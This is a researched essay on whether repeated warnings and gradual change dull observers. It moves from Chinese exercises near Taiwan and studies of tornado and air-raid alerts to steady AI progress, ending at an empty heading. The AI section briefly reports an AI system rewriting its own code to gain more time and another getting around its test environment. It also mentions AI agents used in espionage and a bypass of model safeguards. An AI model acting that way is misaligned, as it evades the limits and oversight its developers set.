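If the flights were mainly training, they would follow the army's calendar and its units' training needs. The analyst Tristan Tang told TaiwanPlus that training needs probably drove the record activity of 2025. Bloomberg's *China Sends Fewer Flights Near Taiwan in Sign of Training Shift* (2026) likewise interpreted January's drop in flights as a sign that the army was adjusting its training. Justice Mission fits this explanation less well, because December is normally a slack month. Tang thinks it was timed to test whether the command facing Taiwan could stay ready all year.

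Signalling explains the dates of the large exercises better. They followed Pelosi's visit, a meeting between Taiwan's president and another US House speaker, Lai's inauguration and one of his National Day speeches. Justice Mission came shortly after Washington approved $11.1 billion in arms sales. Many people also expected an exercise in October 2025, but Lai left the phrase Beijing most dislikes out of his speech, and none came. Flights also fell to zero while President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026.

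In 2021 Taiwan's defence minister said China intended to "slowly exhaust (us)", according to C4Defence. If so, China would apply pressure where Taiwan's response costs the most. The halving of Chinese flights in 2026 is hard to reconcile with that aim, unless Beijing noticed that missile crews were now responding to them less expensively. The Chinese coast guard patrols fit the aim better. During Justice Mission, Taiwan sent 14 coast guard ships to shadow 14 Chinese ones, and it has kept ships at sea to follow the new patrols in the east.

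The evidence that China is preparing to use its exercises as cover for an attack is not strong. It consists of short notice, repeated use of the same areas and the growth of the landing exercises. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, observes that operations across the strait can vary little, so genuine training and a planned deception would use the same waters. Beijing also passed up chances to make alarming activity routine. Tang thinks that in December 2025 it fired its rockets north from one site partly because firing south-west might have looked like a real attack on the Penghu Islands. If Beijing wanted Taiwan to get used to such launches, it would have reason to fire south-west every time.

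The drop in flights is also evidence against deliberate conditioning, because it interrupted the routine. However, a Taiwanese security official told AFP that the lull might be a trick to make Washington think the threat was easing. If both more flights and fewer flights are signs of deception, the number of flights cannot be used to test the idea. Steps that neither training nor a public threat requires, such as quietly building up blood stocks, would be better evidence.

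### Invasion or blockade

An invasion would be much harder to disguise than the fig leaf image suggests. China would have to gather landing ships and probably civilian ferries, load ammunition and fuel, prepare hospitals, and then supply an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. American agencies argued in 1978 that a Warsaw Pact force strong enough to win would be too large to hide, and that argument is stronger for a force that must cross the sea. During the lull of March 2026, the analyst Ben Lewis was concerned but saw no indication that China was preparing for major military action.

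Paparo's figures are the strongest evidence against this. If dozens of brigades practise landings every summer, ship loading and massed landing craft become weaker signs of an invasion, and analysts have to rely on the few preparations that the summer exercises leave out. China could also do some of the slow preparations months ahead, as the Warsaw Pact might have, which would shorten the warning but probably not remove it.

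A blockade needs far less preparation. China rehearsed one in Justice Mission, which closed zones around the main ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung and affected 857 international flights. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025), the Chinese coast guard practised "interception and detention operations". With the ships already in place, Beijing could have begun a blockade by ordering them to stop merchant vessels.

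To impose a blockade, China would still have had to do several things that it did not do in December. Shipping slowed but continued, and there were no reports of Chinese crews boarding Taiwanese ships. Tang notes that a true blockade would probably also close the passage of about 60 nautical miles between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni, while the exercise zones stayed well away from Japan's islands. If China feared an American response, it would also want to prepare for a wider war, and those preparations would be more visible.

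The new coast guard patrols may be a better cover for a blockade than any named exercise. In June 2026 large Chinese government ships entered restricted waters off southern Taiwan and hailed foreign merchant vessels by radio, which could also be the first step in a blockade. Patrols on that side of the island continue month after month without setting off the alerts that an announced exercise does. Ho and Morris suspect that Beijing wants to turn occasional incursions into "a new accepted baseline".

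However, surprise would matter less in a blockade than in an invasion. A landing force can seize a port in hours, but a blockade takes weeks to exhaust a country's supplies, and other governments can respond in that time. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and a few days' notice would let it bring in only the tankers already close to port. Larger reserves of fuel and food would help even if no one recognized the blockade on its first day.

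## Experiments on habituation, gradual change and false alarms

Historical cases cannot show how much repetition matters on its own. Israeli officers in 1973 had watched years of manoeuvres, but they also believed that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft. Taiwan's air force cut its scrambles mainly to save money. Experimenters can repeat a warning, or slow down a change, while keeping most other things the same. Their volunteers have usually been students or members of the public reacting to coloured dots, winter weather or sirens, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on analysts who watch the same army for years.

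### Habituation, tiredness and belief

If you touch a snail's tentacle every few seconds, the snail pulls it back less each time until it hardly moves. A sharp tap elsewhere on the body brings the reaction back, so the snail's muscles are not worn out. In 1966 the American psychologists Richard Thompson and William Spencer used signs like this to define habituation. The response fades faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and it returns after a rest or when something new happens.

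Reasonably lowering the estimate works differently. Someone who knows that the town tests its siren at noon on Mondays has good reason to ignore it then. They will still ignore it after a week's holiday, but not after a notice that the tests have moved to Tuesday.

| | Habituation | Tiredness | Lower estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a rest | Response returns | Response returns | Response stays low |
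| When the stimulus changes | Response returns | Response stays low | Response returns if the change looks like evidence |
| After news about the danger | Little change | Little change | Response follows the news |

The Soviet physiologist Evgeny Sokolov found that people who had stopped reacting to a regular tone reacted again when one tone was skipped. The alarm over the quiet days near Taiwan in early 2026 may have been a similar reaction. But most research on habituation concerns reflexes and other simple reactions over seconds or minutes. It probably applies to a sentry who hears the same buzzer all night, but less clearly to an analyst who studies a report carefully and then writes "routine exercise".

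### Sensitivity and criterion

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, partly to study radar operators. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a real signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. An operator who misses a bomber may have been unable to distinguish it from clutter, or may have seen a suspicious blip but wanted more evidence before reporting it.

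*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation (LeClerc, 2014), describes an experiment in which volunteers looked after a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level, which differed between groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

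| Computer advises salt at a freezing chance of | Freezing nights with advice (of 18) | Mild nights with advice (of 42) | Share of advice that was false | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 38 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 29 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 7 | 8 | 53% | $70,000 |

Weather services publish the share of warnings that were false, which they call the false-alarm ratio. Signal detection theory uses the false-alarm rate, the share of quiet occasions that brought an alarm. It combines this with the hit rate, the share of real events that brought one, to measure sensitivity:

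d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. At the 20 per cent setting, the hit rate is 89 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 69 per cent, so d′ is 1.22 − 0.50, or about 0.7. At the 30 and 40 per cent settings, it is about 0.6. The computer therefore told freezing nights from mild ones about equally well at each setting, but its criterion changed. The criterion is usually measured by c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It rises from −0.86 to −0.13 and then to 0.58 as the computer becomes more reluctant to advise salt.

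With a better forecast (a d′ of 2), the computer could have caught the same 16 freezing nights with about 9 false alarms instead of 29.

Years of harmless exercises can shift an observer's criterion or reduce their sensitivity. The criterion shifts when the observer's estimate of danger falls or the alert threshold rises, but the observer can still tell an odd exercise from an ordinary one. Sensitivity falls when the observer pays less attention. Raising the alarm more readily then produces more alarms but does not restore the observer's ability to tell the exercises apart.

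### Shocks, salt and unreliable alarms

In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. The renewed threat frightened them less, as measured by heart rate and skin conductance. Breznitz also varied the pacing of the warnings, the stated probability of the threat and the time people had to protect themselves. He tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false, an approach that still interests emergency planners. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness by agencies to limit scepticism.

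Breznitz showed that a cancelled threat can weaken the reaction to the next one, but his volunteers had good reason to react less. The experimenter controlled the shocks and had just shown that his threats might be empty. The volunteers may have been calmer because they sensibly judged a shock less likely.

In LeClerc's experiment, people could check the advice against the weather. LeClerc analysed 354 students and scored how much the advice changed their decisions, with 1.00 meaning that they behaved like people who had received no advice. The score was 1.05 for students whose advice was false 68 per cent of the time and 1.16 for those at 64 per cent. Cutting false alarms further to 60 per cent made no real difference. At 53 per cent the score fell to 1.00, perhaps because the computer failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights. This last group still trusted the forecasts as much as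 any other, although always following the advice would have left them with the least money.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) presented the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* as evidence of a modest cry-wolf effect. In a statement reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. Telling people the chance of freezing helped more than cutting false alarms. At the 20 per cent setting, this information raised the score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions.

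Showing people probabilities can also lead to worse decisions. In LeClerc's related experiments, people who saw about a 17 to 23 per cent chance of freezing salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. A government told that there is a one-in-five chance of invasion might likewise take fewer precautions.

The road managers faced false-alarm ratios between a half and two-thirds, but an army that exercises every autumn may give its neighbours nothing but false alarms for decades. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment with a wider range, in which alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. Most students responded at about the rate at which the alarms were true, answering roughly a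 quarter of them when a quarter were true.

Answering alarms in proportion to how often they are real is a poor strategy. A student who answers a quarter of them at random will catch only about 6 of every 25 real ones and will still respond to many false ones. It is better to answer every alarm if the danger is serious and none if it is trivial.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false, and the proportion varies from place to place, which provides a large natural test. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for storm strength and other influences on the number of deaths. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But longer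 warning times saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters could not expect to save lives just by changing the threshold for issuing warnings.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on telephone interviews with 804 people, conducted within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. The interviews are more direct evidence of what people did than deaths are. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. According to the regression figures, a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action and 39 per cent lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

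The people interviewed did not seem to know that their warnings were often false. About 65 per cent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though most of the counties had false alarm ratios above one half. Their ratings did not predict what they did. Habituation could explain this, since it does not require people to have an opinion about the warnings, but so could some unmeasured difference between counties. Only 11 per cent of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

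Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found the opposite when they surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States online in the summer of 2016. On average, residents estimated that 39 per cent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, while the actual figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The actual figure did not predict whether residents had taken action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so, and 58 per cent of residents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to heed the next warning. Most reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not appear, and anger did not increase.

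Small samples alone don't explain the disagreement. If the figures from Trainor and colleagues applied to the whole range, raising the share of false alarms from zero to 100% would cut the odds of acting on a warning by more than four-fifths. In both of Lim and colleagues' comparisons, the odds rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. But nearly a third of their participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so the surveys include few places with reliable warnings to compare.

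From about 2012, the US National Weather Service put more effort into avoiding false alarms. The share of warnings that were false fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected. The average warning time dropped from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This is what one would expect if forecasters became stricter about issuing warnings without getting much better at telling which storms would produce tornadoes. The policy is sound only if people respond better to warnings when fewer are false, and the evidence on that is divided.

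### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence on repeated warnings in war comes from Ukraine in the months after Russia's 2022 invasion. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, combined 3,256 air-raid alerts from March to September 2022 with location data from about 17 million mobile devices. They compared how far people moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the thirty minutes after it. At first, movement rose sharply within minutes of an alert, but by the summer the response was much smaller.

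The researchers checked whether people were sheltering more efficiently instead of ignoring the alerts. In the spring, the altitude recorded by phones dropped after an alert as people went underground, but by the summer this had stopped too. Ukrainians also learned to stay indoors behind two walls, but the decline in response was almost as steep among people who were away from home or already on the move. The decline was also similar whether many or few recent alerts in a place had been followed by attacks. The response fell most among people who had recently spent the longest time under alert, a pattern the researchers call alert fatigue.

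They estimated that people's response to the alerts prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 per cent of the casualties that did occur. The total was therefore roughly 26 to 31 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If people had kept responding as they did in the spring, they would have avoided another 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in the later months. These figures assume that the link between movement and casualties in the first weeks was causal and stayed the same as the war changed.

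"Fatigue" covers habituation, tiredness and a willingness to live with risk, and the data cannot separate them. The data also do not fully rule out that people reasonably lowered their estimate of the danger. The researchers counted an alert as true if an attack followed in the area, but residents care about whether they will be hit. The casualty estimates imply roughly 3,600 recorded casualties over the period, or about one per alert, and most Ukrainian regions have more than a million inhabitants. Someone who had come through a hundred alerts unhurt had good reason to expect to come through the next one too, even if a missile landed somewhere in the region. The median alert lasted an hour, so sheltering every time meant losing a lot of sleep and work to avoid a tiny chance of harm. Even so, when millions of people chose not to shelter, some of them died as a result.

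The response to local alerts partly recovered when the government issued special nationwide warnings, such as around Independence Day. On those days, people responded about 50 per cent more strongly than at other times in the same period. Habituation could explain this, because the special warnings were new, but so could a change in beliefs, because the warnings were evidence of danger. People near the front responded about twice as strongly as people 275 kilometres further away.

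Phone records from Chile suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) examines messages sent during a disaster that killed 137 people. The first alerts emptied the warned areas within an hour and a half, and later ones had less effect. This does not necessarily mean that people had tired of the alerts, because those who had already left could not evacuate again.

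These findings may apply less to soldiers, because a unit under orders goes on alert whether or not its members feel alarmed, while a civilian decides alone whether to go to the cellar. This is a reason to set responses in advance, as Taiwan has done for large exercises. Governments are more like the civilians, since ministers can weigh each alert afresh and nobody orders them to act.

### Changes too slow to notice

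Daniel Simons and two colleagues showed in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000) that people can stare at a picture and miss a large change in it. An object faded away or changed colour over about 12 seconds, and many viewers noticed nothing. In one experiment, people spotted more changes when a brief interruption hid the moment of change than when the change happened slowly in plain view. Slow changes lack the flicker of movement that normally draws the eye to a sudden one. People also miss gradual changes in faces. In a 2006 experiment by a Belgian team, only 15 per cent of viewers noticed a gradual change in someone's expression on a single viewing.

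In a 2004 study, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson rotated a photographed scene one degree at a time, and viewers often accepted a very different angle as the original. When the picture jumped straight back to its starting position, people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed the jump. They had kept track of the scene's current angle without realizing that it had changed. Comparing the latest exercise with the earliest one on file may likewise reveal gradual changes that people missed.

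Watching a picture for 12 seconds differs greatly from watching an army for ten years, because analysts have records and can measure a trend that nobody could see. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly raised the separate question of what gradual change does over decades in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. When the next generation begins, the stocks are smaller, and the new scientists measure losses from that lower level. This can happen even when everyone observes and compares accurately, because they are using the wrong starting point.

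Pauly offered an argument and some anecdotes, and others later looked for the effect. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many species that they said were depleted as the youngest. Military staffs, where officers change posts every two or three years, seem at least as exposed to the effect as fishing villages.

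The baseline can also shift within one person's memory. Frances Moore and colleagues, in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People remarked on temperatures that were new to their area but stopped after a few years of similar weather. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Their posts still became gloomier in extreme temperatures, so they had stopped talking about the weather without getting used to it. A fall in the number of worried reports about a neighbour's exercises might likewise be weak evidence of how dangerous the exercises are. However, posts measure only what people think is worth mentioning, and someone can know that a summer is hot without posting about it.

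Presenting a gradual trend differently can partly restore people's attention to it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues showed 799 participants either a town's winter temperatures over the years or a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The trends were equivalent, but participants who saw the lake data judged the effect of climate change to be greater, a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because people saw a sudden break between the years when the lake froze and the years when it did not.

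A warning staff could do the same with yes-or-no records, such as whether any Chinese aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait that week. But the sudden break in such a chart is partly an illusion. The chart may make readers more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at judging when one is warranted. That would correct a threshold that had drifted too high, but could otherwise lead them to raise alarms too readily.

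### When threats become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an effect that can make people more responsive, whereas all the effects described so far make them less so. The researchers showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call purplish dots blue. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent.

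The same happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected ambiguous ones they had earlier approved. A security service that faces fewer real threats might similarly begin to see threats in behaviour it used to ignore.

Airport baggage screeners seem to do the reverse. In laboratory versions of their work, people miss a larger share of guns and knives when weapons are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explained the contradiction by giving 51 people the dot task with and without feedback. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue became rare. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. In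 both conditions, their criterion for calling a dot blue shifted, while their sensitivity hardly changed.

Analysts who watch exercises get lopsided feedback. Those who worried learn that they were wrong each time the troops go home, while those who wrongly dismiss the signs don't find out until the war starts. Judging by the dot experiments, this should make analysts more reluctant to warn, as Israeli officers became after each harmless activation of Hamas's SIM cards. Officials who decide what counts as a "provocation" rarely learn whether they were right, because there may be no right answer, so they are more likely to widen the definition when serious cases become scarce.

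Another of Levari and colleagues' experiments fits conditioning more directly. When they made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. An army that moves from two exercises a year to twenty makes alarming sights more common, and an exercise that would once have stood out may look ordinary beside the rest. Instructions and payment did not help people keep their original standard, so telling analysts to be vigilant probably will not help much either. A written definition with old examples attached is more likely to help.

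### What rests on the fable

Habituation is the best established of these effects, though mostly for simple reactions. Experiments also give solid evidence that people miss slow changes in a picture and that how often they see something changes how they classify it. Field studies of weather and fish give good support for the idea that people's baselines shift over years, but nobody has tested this on military staffs.

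The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less because earlier warnings were false, is weaker than its fame suggests. The evidence for it comes mainly from small laboratory effects and tornado studies that contradict one another. Ukrainians did respond less to later sirens than to early ones, but their response faded no more slowly where more of the sirens had been true. The villagers in Aesop's fable are right to ignore the shepherd boy because he lies for fun, so his cries give them no information about wolves. An honest warning service still gives people some information about the danger, even if three in four of its warnings are false.

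The story that a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it boils is false. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how much heat amphibians can bear, said the frog becomes restless and tries to get out.

Belief in the cry-wolf effect can itself do harm. In *'Deaf Ears'*, Mackie (2016) calls warning fatigue a "taken-for-granted" idea and writes that agencies may delay or play down a warning for fear of wearing out the public. American analysts did much the same with their readers in 1969, when they stopped forecasting an attack in Laos. The Ukrainian figures suggest that holding back warnings usually does more harm than good. Even after people had tired of the alerts, the casualties the system prevented far outnumbered the extra ones it would have prevented if people had kept responding as they did at first.

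## Whether steady AI progress dulls its observers

Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) worry that its steady progress could dull observers to danger, as an army's exercises every autumn can. Every few months, a company announces a more capable model, people warn about it, and no disaster follows. After enough repetitions, regulators, researchers and the public may learn to discount the next warning. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the analogy with exercises fails in some important ways.

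### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made a related argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but when three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups.

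Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected no equivalent for AI, because people could always argue about whether a given advance was a sign of danger. In his account, people hesitate because nobody else is acting, and this would hold them back at the first sign as much as at the twentieth. His argument therefore implies a late response even if steady progress does not dull observers.

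The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to the conjecture in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in September 2024. One AI system had tried to rewrite its own code to get more time, and another had found a way around its test environment. Years earlier, people had said such behaviour would be a sign of real danger, but each case turned out to have a dull technical explanation. Alexander considered whether people were moving the goalposts, but he suspected that any ability looks unintelligent once someone has explained how it works. An observer who reasons this way can be right about each case and still miss what the cases show together.

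In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, blames the slowness of political institutions, which he compares to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. Such institutions would also respond late to the first warning, so a slow response is not evidence of dulling.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued that gradual progress makes people better prepared. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it wrote that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives the public and governments time to understand them, adapt and make rules.

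### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any piece of text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published a copy of similar size.

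OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm. Little harm followed even after OpenAI lifted the restriction on the model, so the restriction had not been what prevented it. The warning was also early, since machine-written spam and propaganda did become common a few years later, with much stronger models. In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, from a time when it expected a sudden jump to general intelligence. It had concluded from the false alarm that less caution had been needed.

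### Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair that software first.

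| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public |
| 22 May | Anthropic says no company has safeguards strong enough for a public release |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations and says such safeguards do not yet exist |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government restricts foreign access, and Anthropic withdraws the model |
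| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction, and access returns the next day |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals |

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic went from "so disruptive" to a public version in less than three months. Anyone who followed only the headlines could take this for a false alarm.

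For the public version, however, Anthropic added separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. In its tests, these safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

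On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed, and on 9 June it called them robust enough. It may have finished its tests in that week. But in April it had named a condition for release without publishing a test for whether the condition was met, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had dropped.

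### False, self-defeating or borne out

The first of the April warning's two claims, that the model was a leap in hacking ability, has mostly held up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

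Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organizations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched. It also sometimes overrated how serious flaws were. A May update on *Project Glasswing* reported that when security firms checked 1,752 flaws the model considered serious, 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent were serious.

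The second claim was that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done about as well on several tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI answered that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests that were too easy to show a difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend.

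The quiet after April is also weak evidence about the danger, because Anthropic had kept the model away from most people who might misuse it. The warning therefore seems to have partly prevented the harm it described. Repairs cannot have contributed much at first, because by 22 May developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

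The warning was therefore right that the model could exploit flaws, but its claim that the model could find them was unproven, and its claim about harm was still untested. Anthropic wrote in June that many rivals would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. The six-month mark fell in early December 2026.

Criminals and spies already use AI agents in their attacks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies misuse, describes a largely autonomous espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, before Mythos existed. In November 2026 the security company Acronis reported in *BOSSAI* that one operator had used twelve AI agents against organizations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These cases make it harder to say that nothing has happened, though neither shows that Mythos-class models caused a rise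 in attacks.

### What the warning did to its audience

If years of small advances had dulled observers, they should have reacted little to the April announcement. The policy institute IAPS notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that another Anthropic model made a notable jump in February 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that people had been "warned, but refused to believe", which fits the conjecture, but he added that key people now did believe. He did not think Mythos broke the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but he thought its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become frightening.

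Some people did dismiss the announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted an early reaction that it "smells overhyped". That reaction objected that outsiders could not check the model, which would be a fair complaint about a first warning too. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put the odds that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

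Governments became more alarmed. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

The American government had already acted on a low alert threshold. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws, and on 12 June the government barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, which would make this a false alarm. The company was defending its own product, but the government lifted the order after 18 days.

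Customers lost the model for more than two weeks, the sort of disruption that makes officials hesitate next time. But the episode did not obviously make officials less watchful. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models and began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a scale for rating how serious such a bypass is. The scale could prevent needless alarms, or it could make ignoring small ones seem justified.

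### Thresholds written in advance

Several AI companies have written capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require them to add protections to a model. These thresholds should resist a shifting baseline, because the company compares each new model with a fixed description instead of last year's model.

The companies did act when models approached the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. On similar reasoning, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology in July 2025 and its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for hacking in February 2026.

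OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it switched on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to be able to stop. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would leave less careful ones in the lead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic had quietly weakened its policy over time.

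Competition explains these changes better than dulled attention does. Rewriting a commitment requires paying attention to it, and the February argument was about the disadvantages of keeping the pledge, not whether the danger had shrunk. Officials in Taiwan made a similar choice when they stopped scrambling a fighter for every Chinese flight. The effect on safety may still be the same, since a rule that a company relaxes whenever it becomes burdensome never restrains the company.

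Fixed descriptions also cover only the dangers someone thought to describe. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. A year later, the company withheld Mythos Preview in response to what the model had done in tests.

### Limits that move

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as the yardstick.

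Such limits could make gradual change easier to see by turning a smooth curve into a series of yes-or-no events, as the record of frozen lakes did for a warming trend. Human ability is also a steadier reference point than the previous model. But a limit that everyone expects to rise could become a formality, and a company that has safely passed four limits will find it easy to assume that passing the fifth will be safe too.

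Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. If he is right, a model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity score barely changed, and observers watching the score would see another year of little progress. A limit on tested abilities would avoid this, but the companies would need a new test for each danger.

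### Troops that do not go home

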